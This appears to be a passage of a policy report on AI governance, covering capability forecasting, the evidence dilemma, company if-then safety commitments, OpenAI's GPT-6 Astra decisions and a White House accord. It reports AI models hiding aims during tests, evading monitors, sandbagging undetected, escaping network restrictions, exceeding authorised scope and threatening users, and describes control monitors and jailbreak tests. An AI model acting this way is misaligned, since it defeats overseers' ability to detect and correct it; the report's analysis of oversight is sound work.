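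That argument is weaker for incidents that would have come to light without a report, and a company could abuse the arrangement by reporting just before a journalist published the story. It could also neglect its safeguards, knowing that prompt reporting would limit the penalty. Aviation's conditions would deal with some of this, because they exclude deliberate violations and repeat offenders and set a short deadline. But it is harder to judge whether a violation was inadvertent for a company than for a pilot. A developer might choose to skip a check to release a model sooner without intending the accident that follows.

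The law can also protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes, roughly as the 2022 US law on cyber incidents does. Under that law, nobody can sue a company merely for submitting a required report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence, but the opposing party in a lawsuit can still obtain the original records. If AI law did the same, victims would lose access only to the company's own explanation of the transcript and network logs, not to the records themselves. This works only if the developer has kept the logs and told the victims what happened, so this protection should depend on both.

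GovAI recommends a pilot, which is sensible because nobody knows how much more companies would disclose with the protection. A fair test would look at incidents that outsiders discover independently and measure what share companies had already reported. The total number of reports is a weaker measure because it could rise if there were more incidents. If the share rose from 5 of 20 before the pilot to 15 of 20 during it, the protection would probably be working. If it hardly changed, victims would have given up evidence for little extra disclosure.

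## What present data can say about later systems

Test scores, company records and incident reports describe systems that already exist. To prepare for later ones, a government can extend a trend, work out which abilities tend to come before others, or ask people for forecasts. Each method adds assumptions to the data, and these matter more the further ahead the government looks.

### From 16 hours to a working month

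In May 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Suppose a government wants to know when a model will reach 167 hours, about a working month. The gap is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4 doublings

The date then depends on how long a doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 10 months | March 2027 |
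| 4 months | Later estimates from 2026 | 14 months | July 2027 |
| 7 months | Roughly METR's trend since 2019 | 24 months | May 2028 |

The starting value is a lower bound. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, every wait in the table is one doubling time too long.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR gives a better starting point. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working month is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, so at this rate, counting from Astra's release in September 2026, a model would reach it in April 2027. The 89-day doubling time still gives March 2027, while the seven-month doubling time now gives November 2027 instead of May 2028.

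These dates don't show when AI could replace an employee for a month, because the tasks are self-contained and a model still fails half of the tasks at its time horizon. But a legislature that needs two years to pass a law and bring it into force would be too late for all of them, so it can start work before settling which doubling time is right.

### When the trend bends

A trend line is a reasonable guide to next year's models but a poor one to those of 2030, because a change of pace matters little over three doublings and a great deal over ten. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to a working month in 14 months at a constant pace, 12 if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, and 15 if each took 10% longer. Ten doublings, which would bring the horizon to about eight working years, would take 40 months at a constant pace,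 26 if the doublings sped up at that rate, and 64 if they slowed down.

Progress may already have accelerated. METR's November report on Anthropic estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed their minds about such obstacles several times during the study. They also noted that the earlier pace they used for comparison might have been unusually slow.

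Outsiders might notice such a bend late. Anthropic published an estimate of 1.7 times, while METR's benchmark figure was higher, at 1.9, because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue the pace hadn't changed, apart from one step up at Mythos.

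Naam thinks the trend lines instead overstate progress. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Which evidence deserves more weight depends on the risk. METR's trend is fairly relevant to a ministry worried about hacking, because a computer can check whether a cyber attack worked. Naam's figures are more relevant than METR's to a labour ministry that wants to know when AI could do a manager's job.

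### Canaries

A trend line shows how fast a score is rising, but not what the rise will make possible. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding early warning signs, which they named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. It starts with an event that people want to prepare for and has three steps:

1. **List the milestones.** Researchers ask experts what still stands in the way of the event. They keep to what each expert knows, so they ask machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack.
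2. **Map the dependencies.** The experts draw arrows between milestones. An arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B.
3. **Pick the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's examples is election manipulation. Researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns, and might learn that voters stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and regulators could watch the skills that many others depend on. Cremer and Whittlestone also wanted these early warning signs, which they call canaries, to prompt public debate, for example in citizens' panels, while people could still influence the technology.

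Here is a small map for an invented case, in which the event is an AI system running a whole research programme without people:

| Ability | What it directly makes possible |
|---|---|
| Remembering work over weeks | Running long experiments; managing other agents; learning from failures |
| Writing and testing code | Running long experiments |
| Running long experiments | Learning from failures |
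| Learning from failures | Choosing good questions |
| Managing other agents | The research programme |
| Choosing good questions | The research programme |

Memory is the obvious ability to watch for early warning, because three other abilities on the map depend on it directly and all the rest except coding depend on it indirectly. Choosing good questions is a bottleneck even though only one other ability depends on it, and METR's November tests of judgement suggest that models are still weak at this kind of task. A jump in that ability would be a much stronger sign than a jump in memory, but it would leave a government much less time. After a jump in memory, a government would have plenty of time but little certainty, since several abilities would still be missing.

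The map could also be wrong. Perhaps a model can learn from published papers how to choose good questions, without failing at any experiments of its own. That ability would then appear earlier than expected, while the government was still monitoring memory. The experts can reduce this risk by writing down the order in which they expect abilities to appear, then redrawing the map when one appears out of order.

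Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts, although they drew the map themselves and call it far from definitive. Their three canaries were flexible memory, the use of concepts that can't be seen, such as number, and the ability to form abstract representations with separable parts. They thought this last ability underpinned grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become fluent and solved research-level mathematics problems. They may have acquired the ability without anyone recording when, or they may manage without it. It is hard to tell which, because the ability has no widely accepted test, and without one it isn't much use as a canary.

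The method has other limits, most of which Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge. One ability may lead to the next so quickly that nobody has time to respond. A good map could also speed up the research it is meant to warn about, by showing developers what to work on. The method also starts from an event that somebody already fears, so it would not have helped people in 1908 who had never thought of air pollution from cars.

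### How forecasts have done

The third option is to ask people for numerical forecasts and check them against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts, which a single median does not show, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

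The panel has mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists predicted in April and May 2026 what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes.

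The experts' longer-term forecasts look odd beside their shorter-term ones. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, while superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by December implies a doubling about every seven months, but reaching eight hours by 2030 would take only another 1.2 doublings over at least three years. The experts seem either to have expected progress to slow sharply in 2027 or to have given 2030 without comparing it with the trend.

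An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, asked about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, though it noted that the questions change and that later scores might be lower than 33%. According to a comment below the article, the set had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the previous leading models had solved between them.

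The same pattern appeared in an earlier tournament on existential risks. FRI checked 38 questions from that tournament in *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk* and found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and that both groups underestimated AI progress.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compared several groups' forecasts, including his own, with the results in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that only the heads of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. Advances they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in 2025 that very advanced AI might come soon, so he would welcome this conclusion, but he also lists his own misses. For example, he had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best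 model reached 94% by September.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, he chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can climb very quickly.

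*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, erred the other way. It described AI taking over AI research and soon becoming vastly more capable than people. According to Todd, who links to the project's own review, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 27 to 34 months. Some developments came sooner than the scenario predicted, though. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion, and Zvi reads METR's report on Anthropic as showing progress several months ahead of the scenario.

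Forecasts of when general AI will arrive are much harder to grade. FRI's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming it arrives this century, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2039 to 2065. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, the median date for general AI moved later during 2025 even as models scored higher on tests than forecast. The later date could still be reasonable if test scores are weak evidence of progress on the abilities that models still lack.

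A badly worded question can also undermine a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked what percentage of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects that even the "slow" scenario described something close to human-level AI. The question is also easy to misread. Someone who expects 25% of panellists to choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 25% chance, and may be certain that most of the panel will choose another answer. Comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its report after readers pointed this out.

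Forecasts of AI's effects on society have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one. Most of the failed forecasts were about test scores, which measure performance on the kind of task where AI improves fastest. A government should probably expect the next benchmark result to exceed the experts' median forecast, but it shouldn't assume that unemployment will too.

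AI systems now make forecasts themselves. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition, in September 2026, and that FRI had found in July that the best systems were level with superforecasters. This makes forecasts easy to obtain, but governments mostly need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they adopt a policy and are harder to make. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested it about a year earlier, and experts think it is still behind the best people.

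Even a correct answer to a conditional question can mislead. Legislators are more likely to pass an AI safety law after alarming news. A forecaster might therefore rightly say that a serious incident is more likely in a year when such a law passes, even if the law itself makes incidents rarer.

### The evidence dilemma

Neither trends nor forecasts can settle what later systems will do, so governments have to decide how much evidence they need before they act. The International AI Safety Report, written by 96 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma", and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes its wording in full. If a government acts early on limited evidence, its measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. If it waits for stronger evidence and abilities then improve suddenly, society may be unprepared or unable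 to reduce the risk at all. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma in which there is less time between the point when evidence is too limited and the point when control becomes difficult.

Several prominent people have argued for waiting. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wrote that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The danger of acting too early is real, because a legislature that guesses wrongly can burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones, as a fixed compute threshold might do when training becomes more efficient.

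Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is biased, so a government that waits for it will systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly prejudiced statements than about its subtler biases. And much of the research depends on companies that regulation would affect.

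Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence with those made by the tobacco industry. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison shows that industries can misuse such calls, though not that everyone who makes one today is misusing it.

Their main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, such as releasing a certain model. Process regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, keep records and report incidents. Regulators who lack information may have good reason to postpone a ban, but they also have reason to adopt reporting rules quickly, because those rules would provide some of it. A badly chosen registration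 threshold would do limited harm, such as making some companies file unnecessary forms.

Supporters of reporting rules expect the objection that reports will lead to stricter laws later. They answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded people, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A more serious weakness is that a reporting rule doesn't restrict what developers do. If the danger is close, a government could have excellent records of a dangerous model and still fail to delay it.

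In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 others published an article calling for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues called its proposals vague and complained that five of the 17 had not disclosed their links to industry. The California report, which Bommasani helped to write the following year, is more specific. It recommends policies that generate evidence, such as public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harm after release.

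The California report also accepts a broad range of evidence, including history, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing. It notes that we can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without watching one explode. The report still recommends, as Casado does, that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk. However, it treats ignorance of that risk as a reason to require more information, while Casado treats it as a reason to wait.

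The two groups now agree about most reporting rules but still disagree about when a government knows enough to forbid something. That disagreement can't be resolved by reporting rules alone.

### When more monitoring is worth the delay

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new class of AI system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would do 50 units of harm. A strict rule would prevent all the harm but cost the economy 10 units. If the government never acts, the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15 units, which is more than the cost of acting now.

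The government could also monitor for a year at a cost of 1, and impose the rule only if it found evidence of danger. If the systems were dangerous, they would do 8 units of harm during that year. Suppose monitoring detects 80% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of harmless cases:

| Outcome | Chance | Cost | Chance × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and detected | 0.24 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 4.32 |
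| Dangerous and missed | 0.06 | 50 | 3.00 |
| Harmless, false alarm | 0.07 | 10 | 0.70 |
| Harmless, no alarm | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |

With the cost of monitoring included, the total is about 9.0, slightly better than acting now. If monitoring detected only 60% of dangers, the total would be 10.9 and the government should act at once. Waiting is worthwhile here only if monitoring detects at least 70% of dangers.

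This gives a value for the reporting rules that Casper and colleagues want. If such a rule raised the detection rate from 60% to 80%, the government's best option would improve from acting now, at 10 units, to waiting, at about 9.0, so the rule would be worth up to about 1 unit.

Entrenchment changes the answer again. If businesses came to depend on the systems during the year and the strict rule then cost 20 instead of 10, waiting would cost 12.1, even with the better monitoring. As Collingridge's argument implies, waiting is justified only if a year of observation is worth more than the control the government loses in the meantime.

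People disagree most about the 30% chance of danger. With 80% detection and no entrenchment, a year of monitoring is the best choice for anyone who puts that chance between about 8% and 34%, so people who estimate 10% and 30% would want the same policy. But this result depends on the harm being limited. If a dangerous system might do thousands of units of harm within the year, even a small chance of danger would justify acting before monitoring.

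### Which risks give warning

The detection rate in that example surely differs between risks. It should be fairly high for misuse that requires skill, because evaluators can test the skill directly. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and OpenAI warned in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Hacking tests have shown a similar build-up of skill over several years. Job losses and dependence on AI should also appear in surveys and payroll records before they become extreme, although governments may argue for a long time about the cause.

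Rare disasters give much less warning. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which made nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failure per flight would still have about a 5% chance of making nine good flights in a row.

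Concealed aims are even harder to assess. A model might behave well in testing and pursue something else once it is in use, and Bommasani and colleagues report early signs of this in experiments. These signs are visible partly because current models are bad at hiding them. Suppose evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a model has a concealed aim, and their test passes every honest model and 95% of deceptive ones. After a pass, the chance is still about 9.5%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if the model recognised it every time. Evaluators would need a different kind of evidence, such as reliable inspection of the model's internal workings.

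Some abrupt jumps in ability have precursors that the right measurements can detect. In a task with 100 steps, where a single mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time succeeds in about 5% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37%, and at 99.9% in 90%. An evaluator who recorded only finished tasks would see the system go from useless to dependable within a few releases, while one who measured accuracy per step would have had advance warning.

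Measuring steps would not predict a jump that came from a new training method, because earlier models would not have been trained with it. The first evidence would be the new model itself, probably inside the company that trained it. A longer series of public data would not help much. Testing the model before the company used it, and requiring the company to stop if the results were bad, would matter more.

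## Company commitments triggered by evidence

Several AI developers have promised to restrict or stop their own work if tests show that a model has become dangerous. In this kind of promise, called an if-then commitment, the company states a condition, monitors for it, and takes a stated action if the condition holds. People who disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive can still agree on what a company should do if it finds that it has built one. The company can also settle the rule before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less to lose from a strict rule.

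A complete commitment has five parts: an indicator, a capability threshold, a required safeguard, a decision-maker, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing. The table shows one threshold from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and one from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part | OpenAI: cyber security, "Critical" level | Anthropic: automated AI research |
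|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Automated hacking tests and expert assessments | The pace of AI progress, and how many research jobs AI could do |
| Threshold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI |
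| Safeguard | Controls that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, during development as well as after release | Security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, published risk reports |
| Decision-maker | The chief executive or a delegate | Anthropic, with outside review of its risk reports |
| If the safeguard is missing | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No unconditional promise to pause |

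OpenAI's framework also covers biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. A model at the lower threshold, "High", needs safeguards before release. A model at "Critical" also needs them during development, because a thief or the model itself could do harm before release.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and can ask for more research, but it only advises. The chief executive can decide without it, and the board can reverse the decision. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought this version of the framework clearly better than the last but not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally doesn't state how sure it must be that a safeguard works. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness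 team, which did those assessments, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies it.

The choice of indicator can matter as much as the threshold. One of OpenAI's indicators for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. If OpenAI took three months to confirm this, its models would by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a superhuman research agent.

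Anthropic would act if the pace of progress doubled. A doubling gives an earlier warning than a larger increase would, but it is easier to confuse with an ordinary good year. The July policy's baseline is the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. METR's November estimate was so close to a doubling that Anthropic could probably argue either way about whether the pace had crossed the threshold.

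### The Astra case

GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented example of a company applying such a threshold.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treats Astra as possibly Critical and pauses internal work that doesn't meet stricter controls | A few days of internal tests, and expert assessments |
| 18 August | Reports a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the early Astra results |
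| 28 August | Restarts the largest run | New security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Declares Astra Critical | Working attacks that used unknown flaws |
| 3 September | Releases Astra, but reserves its most advanced cyber abilities for selected testers | Tests of the safeguards |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. This is a lower bar than proof, which is sensible because a company that waited for certainty might spend months developing a Critical model under weaker controls.

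OpenAI's 2025 framework described safeguards for High models but set no standard for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needed while it was deciding whether Astra had them.

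Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. OpenAI paused only part of its development, and Astra work that already met the stricter controls continued. The framework's wording allows this to be read as a breach. It also allows OpenAI to answer that the duty to halt lasted only until it had specified adequate controls, and that it announced stricter ones on the first day.

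OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents the evidence for the September decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public only that summer. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in one attack it used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. It also broke through an operating system's protections to go from an ordinary user's account to full control.

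The perfect score was probably the least important of these results, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws. The working attacks come much closer to meeting it, but the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few systems. OpenAI made a cautious judgement, and a company that wanted the opposite answer could have pointed to the word "many".

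OpenAI then had to show that its safeguards were good enough. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. That cuts the success rate to about a fifth, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work is:

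1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, including software that looks for misuse and tighter limits on suspicious accounts. But the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone.

OpenAI also tested whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went after decoy targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But Astra's results were harder to check than Sol's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at release, disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without being detected.

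OpenAI warned that the cyber safeguards might stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cyber security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

The measurements led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict what it sold. OpenAI also went from "cannot rule out" to a public release in only 27 days, under a standard that it wrote, and it decided for itself whether it had met that standard.

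### Pauses prompted by incidents and alignment tests

OpenAI began restricting its research before it had the Astra results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped research-cluster runs that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it described the training pause as a response to that incident. The attack probably started the slowdown, and the Critical finding then made the new controls stricter.

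Those controls include a monitor that inspects a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. A competitor that skipped it could do more research with the same chips.

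A second pause followed on 20 September, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Anthropic also reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

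No published capability threshold seems to have required these last three decisions, which were about what models had done or tended to do rather than what they could do. A company needs rules for both capability and behaviour, because a strong model may be safe enough to use if it stays within its limits, and a model that ignores its limits may be only a nuisance if it is weak. The published rules are much more precise about capability.

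The advantage of using an incident as a trigger is that people can hardly dispute that it happened. But incidents come late, and in 2026 developers sometimes took weeks to find one. The test that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra worked better because it came before the release, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of it.

It would be even more useful as a standing rule. ITHome's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a "safety case" process in which OpenAI requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Outsiders could hold OpenAI to this process if the company also stated which test results would block a release.

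### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic once had a firmer commitment. Its original policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter protections for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the old wording, which required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". The company dropped this promise on 24 February 2026.

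Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which parties acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. The total danger depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops and the others don't, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic accepted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also argued that AI was changing too fast to specify years ahead which tests and protections would be right.

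Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to follow the industry recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also publishes risk reports and safety goals. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

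A pause by one company makes the world safer if the danger from that company's next model is greater than the extra danger from rivals who take its place. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Anthropic would be estimating both while it stood to lose a great deal of money by pausing.

Critics object to who makes that judgement. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. If a company can rewrite a threshold when obeying it becomes difficult, the threshold constrains the company only until then. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The metaphor supports the critics, because Odysseus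 had his crew tie him up knowing that he would want to change course once he heard the Sirens.

OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than a general right to revise, but OpenAI's requirements would still depend partly on what the least careful company does.

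Companies can have good reasons to revise their policies. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, and a test from 2023 may be useless for a model built in 2026. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and some of those changes may well be improvements. The critics' objection applies when a company can change a rule after seeing the result. Developers could answer much of this objection by applying each new version only to models whose training had not yet begun, unless the change made the rule stricter.

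Anthropic's summer pause shows that a company may stop some work without having promised to. But the pause lasted weeks and covered only part of its training, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant falling a year behind. Its argument about competitors better supports rules that cover all developers. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments.

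### What companies tell each other and governments

A promise to be careful if others are careful works only if each company knows what the others are doing. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement could help, since a member that found a worrying ability in its model could warn the others to look for it in theirs. But the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, and sharing a discovered threat doesn't show competitors how well a company's safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute reviewed company practices in 2025 and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with the rest of the industry.

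Companies also differed in what they promised to tell governments. The institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more than its second level of protection. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to" share information about a serious risk that it had not reduced. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI voluntarily promised in August 2026 to have government agencies test Astra.

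Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, designed a more regular arrangement. Whittlestone had co-written the 2021 plan for governments to monitor what any customer could buy. After GPT-4 came out with little technical information, she and Mulani proposed on GovAI's blog that developers voluntarily give the British government confidential "training run reports" on their most powerful models. Each report would contain:

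- **Capability evaluations.** The developer would list every test it ran and the results, including tests for dangerous abilities.
- **Computing power.** It would state the amount of computing, the training time, the number and type of chips, and where they were.

Developers would send the government a first report before training and fuller versions during training and around release, ideally with at least a month's notice before training and another month's before release. A policy manager and two technical experts would read the reports and advise the rest of government. Officials would still need the reports even with direct access to a model, because they can't tell from a finished model what is coming next, and the government might not have the expertise to repeat every test.

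The Astra case shows why the updates would matter. A report required a month before the release would have been due around 3 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical. The government would have needed the next update to learn this, the most important fact about the model.

Mulani and Whittlestone see two main dangers. The reports could leak to competitors, and companies might run fewer tests if they feared what officials would do with a bad result. They suggest tight security and assurances about how the government would use the information, possibly including some protection from liability. A voluntary scheme would also not cover any developer that chose not to join.

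### The White House accord

The broadest company commitment so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
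2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

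The accord goes further than the two company frameworks by giving an outside auditor a regular role, but it has no capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, a particular finding about Astra called for a specific response. A signatory of the accord could discover the same abilities, record them accurately, report them to its board and carry on. Its auditor could still truthfully confirm that every control had worked as the company intended.

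The quality of the audits will depend on the standards that the companies are to develop together. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single method of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, but financial auditors work to standards that the audited company doesn't write. If one AI auditor looked for missing log files and another tried to break out of the test environment, both could report that the controls worked, but their reports would mean very different things.

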